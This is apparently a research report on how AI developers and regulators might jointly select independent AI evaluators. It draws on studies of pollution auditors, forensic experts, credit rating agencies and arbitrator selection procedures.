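The best evidence on how evaluators behave when their client chooses and pays them comes from Gujarat in western India. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit rules for a random half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

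The existing system had several formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements.

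To find out the true levels of pollution, staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. At the plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as compliant.

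Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

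Sorting does not explain the improvement well. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. But a firm with several teams could have sent its more careful people to the plants under the new rules, and the estimate is less certain in a smaller sample that allows for the plants' true pollution (p = 0.12). The most natural explanation is still that the firms reported differently because their incentives were different. Under the old rules, as Duflo and colleagues point out, an auditor could win business by building a reputation for leniency.

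The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They found signs that the checks and bonuses themselves mattered. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, and auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after somebody rechecked one of their plants. Random assignment alone might have achieved much less, because a plant could still have offered money to its assigned auditor. Duflo and colleagues also argue that checks alone would have been weak, because leniency would still have helped an auditor get rehired.

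Control over access often gives developers the kind of influence over AI evaluators that paying a fee would. METR takes no payment, but it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. Its list of model evaluations includes twelve partnerships with developers between March 2023 and September 2026. Nine covered an OpenAI model and five an Anthropic model, including two that covered both. A developer that ended such a relationship would take away a large part of METR's material. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that formal independence is not enough, because an auditor might still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which draws on earlier work about legal protection for them.

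None of this proves that any AI evaluator has softened a finding to keep its access. The nearest thing to direct evidence is METR and Redwood's remark that they were wary of deterring developers when they drafted their Hugging Face report, though they were concerned about outside access in general. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

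### Allegiance

An expert witness may favour the side that hired them because the lawyer chose someone who already agreed, or because the expert came to agree after taking the job. These two causes are hard to separate using records of real trials. To separate them, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and deceived them into believing they were working for either the defence or the prosecution. No lawyer chose the experts, so any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the experts' beliefs about who had hired them.

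The experts scored each offender on the Static-99R and on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations on some measures. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a gap of that size would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in three cases the prosecution's experts scored about three points higher on the checklist on average. In nearly a third of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher.

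This effect is similar in size to the sorting in the table. The gap of 0.85 standard deviations is between two opposing sides, so if each side pulled its experts equally far, an expert moved a little over 0.4 standard deviations from neutral. A developer that chooses among three evaluators with moderately good guesses gains about the same amount. The comparison is rough because 0.85 was the largest gap and the two sides may not have pulled equally. But the two effects can add up, because an evaluator picked for leniency can still shift further in the developer's favor after it starts work.

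The experts do not seem to have noticed their own bias. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores to compare with the others', but Pacific Standard reports that this did not change how participants saw themselves. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist, told the magazine that his colleagues see the problem in the profession but not in their own work. Even a sincere assurance from an AI evaluator that its client did not influence it is therefore weak evidence.

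Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. They told each participant that their client was the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that tried to produce allegiance by sending participants a letter from one party, of which only one succeeded.

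The German study is weaker evidence about professionals than Murrie's, because most of its participants were students and they worked online for a voucher worth €5 or €7. Its result is still relevant to AI evaluations, which often include a long report as well as a verdict. Two evaluators might both call a risk low, while one puts the developer's best evidence in the summary and the other opens with a gap in the monitoring. What a regulator asks for next could then depend on which report it read.

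Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy by having half of the participants list competing hypotheses and compare each piece of evidence against all of them. This did not significantly change the ratings or the choice of evidence. Earlier researchers had found that telling people to consider both sides did not remove allegiance either. Standardised scoring looks more promising, because the effect in Murrie's experiment was larger on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the expert's judgement than the Static-99R does. Reviewing a developer's risk report requires a lot of judgement, so it may be more exposed to allegiance than an automated set of test questions.

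Embedded evaluators may be even more prone to allegiance bias. Murrie's experts only read files and believed that one side had hired them, whereas an embedded evaluator works among the developer's staff for weeks or months. Bazerman and colleagues, whose work on auditors Duflo and colleagues cite, suggested that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate when their incentives changed, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. An evaluator hired by a regulator might instead overstate risks, just as the prosecution's experts gave higher risk scores.

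### Dropping evaluators and shopping for results

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to default, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes a practice in which the issuer could see a proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it. If the issuer disliked the rating, it could refuse to pay, and the agency would not publish it. The issuer could then ask another agency. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2008 that Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, one of the three main agencies, had acknowledged that a lot of this shopping went on and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired.

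Ratings can therefore be inflated even when every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modeled a market with truthful agencies and some naive investors and found, according to Bolton and colleagues, that noisier ratings give issuers more opportunity to shop for a favorable one.

Random error lets a developer gain more from shopping than from sorting. In the sorting example, suppose that each evaluator's result is its leaning plus an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A developer that knows the leanings perfectly and chooses between two evaluators in advance gains 0.56 on average. If it commissions both and publishes only the more favourable result, it gains 0.80, because it benefits from lucky errors as well as from leanings. With five evaluators, the average gains are 1.16 and 1.64. Shopping costs more than sorting because the developer has to pay for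 evaluations it never publishes, but it does not require any knowledge of the evaluators beforehand.

Bolton and colleagues added agencies that can knowingly inflate a rating. In their model, an agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good, then proposes a rating, which the issuer can buy or refuse. Some investors see through inflated ratings and others believe them. In the model, two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating and hide the other.

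In the model, if issuers have to pay before they learn the rating, the agency no longer earns more by inflating it, but the issuer can still withhold a rating it dislikes. Preventing this requires disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. Even then, issuers can engage in what Bolton and colleagues call implicit shopping, such as by predicting the ratings and never requesting an unfavorable one, which is again a form of sorting.

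Studies of real ratings fit parts of this account. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences between companies cannot explain this result, because both agencies rated the same ones, but it bears more on agencies' hope of repeat work than on issuers shopping for ratings. Faltin-Traeger (2009), cited by Bolton and colleagues, found that issuers who returned to the market were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favourable early rating. This finding is more relevant to the practice of dropping an evaluator. Neither study assigned agencies to issuers at random, so other differences could account for some of the pattern.

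AI developers can shop for favorable evaluators if their contracts let them block publication, as Anthropic's first tier does. There is no public case of a developer dropping an evaluator because of a bad result. OpenAI kept working with METR after METR and Redwood found flaws in its monitoring, which is some evidence against this kind of shopping. But METR is so well known that people would notice if a developer stopped inviting it. A small firm whose only report was never published would attract much less attention, and a nondisclosure agreement might prevent it from explaining why the report didn't appear.

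### When reputation keeps evaluators honest

Rating agencies' executives often reply that an agency lives by its reputation, so it would be foolish to sell a false rating. The argument has some force. Let *G* be what an evaluator gains from a lenient report, *R* what it would lose if people found out that the report was wrong, and *q* the chance that they do. An evaluator that cares only about money will stay honest if:

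*G* < *q* × *R*

Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator $1 million of extra work, and exposure would cost it $20 million. Concern for its reputation will then keep the evaluator honest only if the chance of exposure is above 5%.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, this discipline is weaker in booms, when fewer investments fail and more investors trust what they read, and for large or repeat issuers, whose business is worth more. Agencies inflate ratings more in both cases. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2008), whose model Bolton and colleagues discuss, found that an agency may even build a reputation for accuracy and later use it to sell inflated ratings. In Gujarat, auditors profited from a reputation for leniency, because the plants hired them and the regulator hardly used their reports.

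Reputation therefore works best when people discover errors quickly and can trace them to the evaluator, and when the evaluator's income depends on people who want the truth. METR meets the last condition better than a commercial firm, because its funding comes from donors rather than developers. Its donors presumably want accurate findings, although they may have their own leanings.

How easily an evaluator's errors can be discovered depends on the type of evaluation. Once a developer releases a model, other researchers can often repeat a test of its abilities and discover that the first evaluator missed something. A judgement about the risk of a catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk at 1% and the true figure is 5%. There is a 95% chance that no catastrophe will happen and the evaluator will look right. If one does happen, the evaluator can say that it never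 called the risk zero. An audit of internal practices falls between the two, because outsiders cannot repeat it, but a leak or an incident may eventually reveal what the auditor missed.

Reputation also does not protect against sorting or unconscious allegiance. Each evaluator in the sorting example reports what it believes, and a lenient one can have an excellent reputation among people who share its view of the evidence. An expert who does not notice their judgement drifting has no reason to correct it, however much they value their reputation.

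### How far the evidence carries over to AI

No published study appears to have measured any of the four channels among AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on when, why and how evaluators can be swayed, and on how cognitive biases, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect their judgement. It adds that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. This is a particular problem in AI, where an evaluator's general view of the technology's dangers may influence a report more than any fee.

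The effect in AI evaluation is probably not the same size as in Gujarat. Auditors there charged little, worked out of public view, and could report a plant as narrowly meeting the legal limit for each reading. An AI evaluator that publishes a detailed report under its own name would find it harder to invent results. AI developers also have fewer fixed limits to aim for, although the thresholds in their own safety policies can serve a similar purpose. A developer that must add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability has a reason to prefer an evaluator who will place the model just below that level.

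The forensic findings may understate the problem for AI evaluation. A court often hears an expert from each side, so a judge can see that they disagree and ask why. Readers of an AI evaluation usually have only one outside report, so the same amount of allegiance could mislead them more. The comparison is too harsh in another respect, because criminal trials set two sides against each other, whereas many AI evaluators and developers say they both want a safe system. It is unclear whether shared aims reduce allegiance or strengthen it, since Otzipka and Volbert list a feeling of being on the same team as one of its causes.

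Researchers can find bias more easily in credit ratings than in AI evaluations. Agencies rate thousands of bonds on similar scales, and later defaults show which ratings were too generous. Frontier AI has few evaluations and no series of catastrophes to check them against. A bias as large as the one in credit ratings could therefore go unnoticed for much longer.

The case for sorting depends least on these analogies, because sorting follows arithmetically wherever evaluators differ and a developer can predict how. Its size is unknown. To estimate how much evaluators' conclusions vary, researchers would need several evaluators to judge the same system separately, with the same access and time. The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, so their joint results cannot show how much their conclusions would have differed if each had worked alone.

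## By what procedures can two parties pick one evaluator?

Two parties can choose an evaluator by working through a list together, by letting one side propose and the other decide, or by leaving the choice to chance or to somebody else. Each method stops the developer from hiring the most lenient candidate it can find, but leaves some room for tactics. Most of the evidence comes from arbitration, where the parties to a dispute help choose the private judge who will settle it.

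A small example makes the methods easier to compare. A developer and an outside party, such as a regulator, have five qualified candidates and rank them differently:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A | B | D | C | E |
| Outside party | E | D | C | B | A |

A is the most lenient and E is the strictest. C and D are about equally strict, but D has more experience, so both sides prefer D to C. We assume for now that each side knows the other's ranking.

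### Mutual consent from a common list

The parties draw up a list of candidates, each privately marks the names it would accept, and they appoint someone both marked. If both marked several of the same names, they can discuss them or draw lots. The method needs only a list that both sides trust, and it is quick when their choices overlap.

The result depends on how many names each side accepts. If both accept their top three, D is the only name in common, and if both accept only their top two, there is no match. A party can therefore gain by accepting fewer names than it finds acceptable and waiting for the other to give way. If the developer accepts only A and B, and the regulator, short of time, extends its list to four names, the developer gets B, which it prefers to D.

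Requiring each side to accept more than half of the names prevents this kind of holding out. If the number of names, *n*, is odd, each side must accept at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them. That makes at least *n* + 1 acceptances in total, so both sides must have accepted at least one of the same names. With five candidates, each side would have to accept three.

### Striking names in turn

In alternate striking, the parties remove names until one is left:

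1. They agree on a list with an odd number of names, so that each side gets the same number of strikes.
2. They toss a coin to decide who starts.
3. They take turns to strike one name each.
4. They appoint the last candidate on the list.

Suppose the developer starts and each side always strikes the candidate it likes least. The developer strikes E, the outside party strikes A, the developer strikes C and the outside party strikes B, which leaves D.

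A developer that thinks ahead might strike C first and leave E for later. The outside party can then strike B, the developer strikes E and the outside party strikes A, which again leaves D. Working backwards from the last strike shows that, if the outside party plays well, the developer can't get an evaluator it prefers to D, whichever one it strikes first. The result is also D if the outside party starts.

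The order of strikes can matter when the two sides agree about a weak candidate. Suppose there are three names and each side strikes one, with the developer going first. The developer ranks them P, Q, R and the outside party ranks them Q, P, R. If the developer honestly strikes R, the outside party strikes P and gets its favourite, Q. But if the developer strikes Q, the outside party has to strike R, and the developer gets P. Weak names are therefore useful to a tactical party, because the other side may have to use its strikes on them. Checking candidates' competence before the list is final would reduce this problem.

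### Striking and ranking at the same time

Many arbitration agencies instead give both parties the same list of *n* names, and each party privately strikes a fixed number, *k*, and ranks the rest. The agency adds up the two rankings for every name that neither party struck and appoints the candidate with the lowest total, breaking ties by lot. At least *n* − 2*k* names survive, so the agency can always appoint someone if *n* is greater than 2*k* and the surviving candidates are willing to serve.

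If each side has two strikes in the example, the developer strikes C and E, the outside party strikes A and B, and D is again the only evaluator left. Neither side could get an evaluator it prefers to D by changing only its own form.

But each party has to guess what the other is writing, and can guess badly. Suppose the developer ranks five candidates P, Q, R, S, T, and the outside party ranks them Q, P, R, S, T. If both are honest, they strike S and T, and a lottery decides between P and Q. If the developer alone strikes Q instead of S, it gets P. But if the outside party also strikes P instead of S, both favourites are gone and the agency appoints R, whom both sides like less than P or Q.

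### One side nominates and the other chooses

One party can draw up a shortlist and the other can choose from it. If the developer must nominate three of the original five, the best it can get is D, by nominating A, B and D. It cannot get B, because the outside party ranks only one candidate below B, so any three names that include B also include someone the outside party prefers. If the outside party draws up the shortlist, it nominates C, D and E, and the developer also picks D.

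This protection disappears if the nominating party can add names. If the developer finds a sixth candidate, X, whom the outside party ranks last, it can nominate A, B and X, and the outside party will pick B. With a second such candidate, Y, the developer could nominate A, X and Y and get A, even though the outside party appeared to choose freely from three names. A fair shortlist therefore has to come from a list that the nominating party does not control, or the other party needs the right to reject all the names.

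When the developer nominates only one person at a time, the outside party's power depends almost entirely on what happens if it refuses. Game theorists have studied a variant that addresses this by removing each rejected name from the list and letting the party that rejected it nominate next. The procedure ends when a party accepts a nominee or only one name is left. In the example, this variant also selects D if both sides play well.

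### What theory and the laboratory say about these methods

The economists de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, compared simultaneous striking and ranking with shortlisting. They ask for two properties:

- **Efficiency.** The procedure never appoints a candidate if both parties would prefer somebody else. In the example this rules out C, because both prefer D.
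- **Minimal satisfaction.** Each party likes the appointee at least as much as the candidate in the middle of its own ranking. With *n* candidates, each party must therefore rank at least (*n* − 1)/2 others below the appointee.

The developer's middle candidate is D, and the outside party's is C. D keeps winning because it is the only candidate good enough for both parties.

De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure in which both parties submit their choices at the same time can guarantee the two properties for every pair of rankings. For some rankings, any such procedure either has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither party could gain by changing only its own) or has one that leads to a bad appointment. They also showed that letting the parties move in turn cannot guarantee the results that striking and ranking would give if both parties were honest.

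Shortlisting does guarantee both properties if the parties know each other's rankings and care only about who gets the job. One party names (*n* + 1)/2 of the *n* candidates, and the other picks one of them. The party that picks always gets at least its middle candidate, because there are too few candidates below the middle of its ranking to fill the shortlist. The party making the shortlist can list its own favourite among the other's top (*n* + 1)/2, along with the candidates the other likes least, so that the other picks that favourite. No other two-move rule for choosing the winner has both properties regardless of which party starts.

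To see whether people behave this way, de Clippel and colleagues recruited 158 students at New York University. The students played 40 rounds, changing partners every round. In each round, pairs chose among five options, which paid each student between nothing and one dollar. Seventy students used striking and ranking, and 88 used shortlisting. The table gives the share of outcomes that failed at least one of the two properties.

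| How the students' preferences compared | Striking and ranking | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the two best options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the three best, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| A more complicated mixture | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in each case, though the difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. In the three cases where the students' interests partly overlapped, a pair earned only three to five cents more per round with shortlisting.

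Under striking and ranking, the share of students who filled in the form honestly ranged from 50% when preferences were exactly opposed to 26% in the complicated case. Practice reduced failures only when preferences were exactly opposed, from 41% in early rounds to 11% in late ones. The theory predicts no improvement in the other cases, because a player who understands the form perfectly can still guess wrong about the other player.

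The weak result for shortlisting in the third row seems to come from resentment. In that row, the two students had the same second choice, which was an obvious compromise. When one student left it off the shortlist and offered a favourite plus two poor options, the other sometimes reacted by choosing a poor option, which left both worse off. Students mostly accepted the same tactic in the second row, where there was no such compromise. A regulator might likewise reject a developer's favourite out of anger at an obviously padded shortlist, or to discourage padding next time.

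Real parties also seem to rank arbitrators tactically. De Clippel and colleagues studied public-sector labour disputes in New Jersey and found 249 cases in which the same two arbitrators appeared on two of an employer's lists and neither had served in between. The employer reversed its ranking of the two in about a third of these cases. Tactics could explain the reversals, but so could a different kind of dispute or something the employer had heard about one of the arbitrators.

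These results support shortlisting from a fixed list, but the students knew exactly how much each option was worth to both of them, whereas a developer and a regulator may have only a rough idea of each other's preferences. Choosing an evaluator can also take weeks and involve people who will meet again, which might make them more cooperative or more vengeful than strangers in a laboratory.

### Each side appoints one

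The parties can also appoint a panel. Each chooses one member, and those two choose a third, who chairs it. In the example, the developer would appoint A and the outside party would appoint E. If A and E have the same preferences as their sides and strike names in turn, they choose D from the remaining three. D decides when A and E disagree, so the parties get D's judgement on the points that matter most, but they have to pay for three evaluators and give all of them access to secret material.

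In some arbitrations, the parties appoint two members and an independent authority appoints the chair, an arrangement that *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* describes as typical. This avoids a deadlock between the two members, but it in effect gives the authority the deciding vote.

The obvious way to game the method is to appoint a partisan. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, relays a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. Both parties might be better off with impartial members, but neither wants to appoint one while the other appoints an ally. In a boundary dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, Slovenia's appointee allegedly told the country's lawyer about the panel's secret discussions and worked with the lawyer on strategy. A member of an AI evaluation panel could do similar damage by passing a developer's technical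 secrets to the state or company that appointed them.

Even arbitrators who try to be fair may favour the side that appointed them, which Puig and Strezhnev (2017) call an "affiliation effect". In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, they tested for this with survey experiments in which professional arbitrators decided how to divide the parties' costs in a hypothetical dispute. The researchers randomly told some participants that one party had appointed them and others that they had a blind appointment, in which arbitrators do not know who chose them. Those with a party appointment were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, which reports results from 266 participants.

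Because participants were assigned at random, the bias cannot be explained by parties choosing people who already favored them. The same was true of Murrie's experiment with forensic psychologists. But each participant decided a short hypothetical case alone, so the experiment does not show how much the bias would change the decision of a three-person panel. Two members' biases might offset each other, leaving the chair to decide much as if neither were biased.

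Records of real disputes are harder to interpret. Van den Berg, whose study Rogers discusses, found that nearly all dissenting opinions by party-appointed arbitrators in investment disputes favoured the party that had appointed the author. Puig found that 65% did, none went against the appointing party, and the rest were unclear. Rogers objects that both researchers counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the majority's decision and only added a point. She also notes that separate opinions appeared in just 22% of the arbitrations in van den Berg's sample, so the figures leave out the many cases in which a party-appointed arbitrator agreed without writing separately. The records also cannot separate sorting from allegiance.

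Rogers argues for keeping party-appointed arbitrators anyway, because they can challenge a comfortable consensus on the panel. This benefit might be greater in AI evaluation, where readers usually see only one outside report. A panel could publish its members' disagreements.

Hiding from arbitrators which party appointed them could reduce the affiliation effect, but it would not stop a party from choosing someone who already agrees with it. An arbitrator might also guess which party appointed them once the arguments start. Striking and shortlisting have an advantage because both sides help choose the same person. If the parties keep their strikes and rankings secret, the evaluator need not learn which side liked them more.

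### Random draw from a vetted pool

In a random draw, the parties or somebody they trust first decide who is qualified, and then draw one name. In the example, each of the five candidates has a one-in-five chance. Nobody controls which qualified candidate is picked, so the selection bias relative to a blind choice from the pool is zero. The draw can still produce the most lenient or the strictest candidate, and it can produce C even though both parties prefer D to C.

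Before the draw, a developer could still try to influence the result by lobbying for standards that exclude strict evaluators or pressing for the inclusion of several lenient ones. After the draw, it could object to the evaluator chosen. Suppose the developer may reject one draw without giving a reason, after which the parties draw from the other four. If it would reject C or E but accept anyone else, the chance of getting A or B rises from 40% to 60%. The right to object therefore needs to be limited to defined grounds, such as a financial conflict, or given equally to both sides.

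The parties can combine strikes with a random draw. If each side strikes one of the five candidates, E and A are removed, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being drawn. This excludes the extremes and gives the parties less control over the result than full alternate striking would. The draw should be open to inspection, since a secret lottery is easy to fake. The pool needs enough candidates for chance to matter, and ideally every candidate could do the whole job, because a draw cannot match a specialist to a particular system.

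### An appointing authority

The parties can name an authority in advance, such as a court or a professional body, to choose the evaluator if they fail to agree by a set date. The authority can consider what skills the job requires, check for conflicts of interest, and hear each side's objections. It needs to know the field and not depend on either party for money or goodwill.

Parties often dislike giving up the power to choose the evaluator themselves. Rogers cites a 2017 survey on international arbitration in which 79% of respondents felt that appointing its own arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process, while only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to make good appointments. The respondents were people involved in arbitration, though, and the public may care more about whether an evaluator is right than whether the developer is comfortable with them.

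A party that expects the authority to favour it can exploit this method by letting the talks fail. For example, a developer has little reason to compromise if it knows that the authority usually appoints former employees of developers. The authority could make this harder by varying its choices or drawing at random from candidates that both sides find tolerable.

### When one side knows the candidates better

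Alternate striking gives both sides the same number of strikes, but the strikes help a party less if it does not know whom to remove. In the earlier example with five candidates, suppose the developer goes first and always strikes its least favourite remaining candidate, while the outside party knows nothing about the candidates and strikes at random. Instead of always getting D, the parties now get A three times in eight, B three times in eight and D one time in four.

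*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines selection bias in 4,699 disputes between American investors and their brokers from 1998 to 2019. In these disputes, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) draws up a random list of arbitrators, and both sides then strike some names and rank the rest.

An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded investors 14 percentage points less of the amount they claimed, after adjustment for differences between the cases. On the median claim of $240,000, this would cost the investor $33,600.

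In 536 disputes for which Egan and colleagues could see the full lists of candidates, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones. Leaning towards the industry should not have helped an arbitrator get selected if both sides knew the candidates equally well, but brokerage firms use the system repeatedly and reportedly keep private lists of whom to strike, while most investors use it once. Investors who hired lawyers specialising in this kind of arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about eight percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators unrepresented investors got.

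Arbitrators also have a reason to favour the firms. FINRA pays them only when the parties select them, and in the researchers' model only the firms can tell which arbitrators favour which side. Every arbitrator therefore tries to appeal to the firms slightly more than the others do, and the whole pool shifts towards the industry. A good lawyer helps an investor choose from this pool but does not undo the shift.

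By the model's estimate, selecting arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award from 53% to 61% of the claim, or by about $60,000. About 60% of the firms' advantage comes from better striking and 40% from the change in the pool. These figures depend on the assumptions that investors strike at random and that arbitrators weigh fees against their own sense of fairness. The evidence that firms select friendlier arbitrators from random lists does not depend on the model, so it is stronger than the estimate of a different system's effect.

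Some changes that sound fair would hurt investors. In the model, raising the number of strikes from four to six for each side, with ten names on the list, cuts the average award by six percentage points. Doubling arbitrators' fees also hurts investors, because arbitrators then gain more from being selected. Lengthening the list to 15 names without adding strikes raises the average award by 3.7 points. If both sides were well informed, more strikes would instead bring results closer to the middle, and arbitrators would have a reason to avoid leaning either way.

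The comparison suggests that a company harmed by an AI system, choosing an evaluator for the first time, would be at a disadvantage against a developer that has dealt with all the candidates. The company could hire an expert to advise on its strikes, or ask for every candidate's past reports and methods before the selection starts. A specialist regulator would be in a better position, and might know more about the candidates than the developer does if it reads confidential reports from several companies. In that case the regulator could use its strikes to get an unusually strict evaluator. A draw with few or no strikes limits the advantage of whichever side knows more.

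### What happens if nobody agrees

A party will rarely accept a candidate it likes less than what it expects to get by refusing, so the rule for resolving a deadlock affects the choice even when no deadlock occurs. For example, suppose the developer nominates one person, whom the outside party can accept or reject. Each party gives its favourite candidate 4 points, its second choice 3, and so on down to 0, and judges a lottery by its average points. The outside party will accept any nominee worth at least as many points to it as the default that follows a rejection, so the developer nominates its own favourite among those candidates.

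| What happens if the outside party refuses | Whom it will accept | Whom the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The developer goes ahead without an evaluation, which the outside party likes even less than A | Anyone | A |
| The developer chooses alone | Anyone | A |
| An authority is expected to appoint B | B, C, D or E | B |
| The parties draw one of the five at random | C, D or E | D |
| An authority is expected to appoint E | E only | E |
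| The developer cannot release the system, and the outside party would rather wait than accept anyone but E | E only | E |

The procedure is the same in every row, but the result ranges from the developer's first choice to its last. In the row with the random draw, the outside party would average 2 points from the draw, so it will refuse A and B. D is worth 3 points to the outside party and 2 to the developer, so neither side does worse with D than with the draw.

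Delay also works like a default. Before release, requiring the system to wait for an evaluation puts pressure on the developer, which may be losing customers to rivals. Once the system is in use, delay mostly hurts the outside party, because the developer keeps earning money while nobody checks the system. So an agreement that looks balanced before release can favour the developer afterwards.

Setting a deadline, with a random draw or an appointment by a neutral authority as the default, gives neither side much reason to stall. But the parties should agree on the list and the default before they know which system the evaluator will examine or what it is likely to find, because after that each will know which default suits it. Striking and shortlisting always produce a name, but they also need a reserve candidate in case the person chosen is unavailable.

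The table compares the methods on the assumption that the candidates are willing to serve.

| Procedure | Sorting | Competence | Speed | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Hard if both sides can afford to refuse | Either side can refuse a weak candidate | Quick if the accepted names overlap, otherwise slow | Likely unless each side must accept a majority of the names |
| Alternate striking | Limited if both know the candidates, easy if only one does | Weak names use up strikes | Quick once the parties have a list | None |
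| Striking and ranking | Limited if both know the candidates, easy if only one does | Tactical strikes can remove someone both sides like | One form each | None if the names outnumber both sides' strikes combined |
| Nomination and choice | Limited with a long enough shortlist from a fixed list, easy if the nominator can add names | The nominator may include weak fillers | Two moves | None if the other side must choose, possible if it can reject everyone |
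| Each side appoints one, and those two choose a third | Each side sorts for its own member, so the chair matters most | Members can combine different skills | Slow and expensive | Possible over the third member |
| Random draw | None within the pool, possible when deciding who enters it | Depends on vetting, and may miss the best specialist | Quick once the pool exists | None |
| Appointing authority | Depends on the authority's own leanings | Can match the evaluator to the job | Depends on how long the authority takes | Ends one, but a party that expects a favourable choice may cause one |

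## How do regulators, courts and treaty inspectorates share the choice with the inspected party?

American prosecutors, British financial regulators and the European Commission usually let the inspected company propose candidates, whom they can reject. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, proposes its own inspectors, and the state may object. In each case the inspection is required whether or not the inspected party likes the candidates. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress considered taking the choice of credit rating agency away from bond issuers, but the regulator never put the plan into effect.

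### Compliance monitors in American criminal settlements

A company that the US Department of Justice accuses of a crime can often settle instead of going to trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, for example, prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain conditions. One condition may be that the company pays for a compliance monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is fixing what went wrong.

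The department's Criminal Division still uses the selection rules that its then head set out in May 2025 (Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*), and the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* page lists them among its current policies. The process has four steps:

1. Within 20 business days of signing the settlement, the company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite.
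2. The prosecutors interview all of them. If they reject any, the company has another 20 business days to propose replacements.
3. The prosecutors recommend one candidate to a committee of four officials, one of whom is an ethics specialist.
4. The recommendation goes to the head of the division, who cannot choose or veto a monitor alone, and then to the Deputy Attorney General's office, which must approve it.

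Each candidate certifies that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no interest in it. The company promises not to employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards. This removes a job with the company as a possible reward for leniency, but a monitor may still hope that other companies will nominate them.

If the company cannot or will not offer acceptable names, and the delay is causing harm, the prosecutors may draw up their own list, but they only give it to the company "for consideration". Galeotti does not explain what happens if the company rejects that list too. The prosecutors' main leverage is the settlement, since a company that breaks its terms risks facing the charge again.

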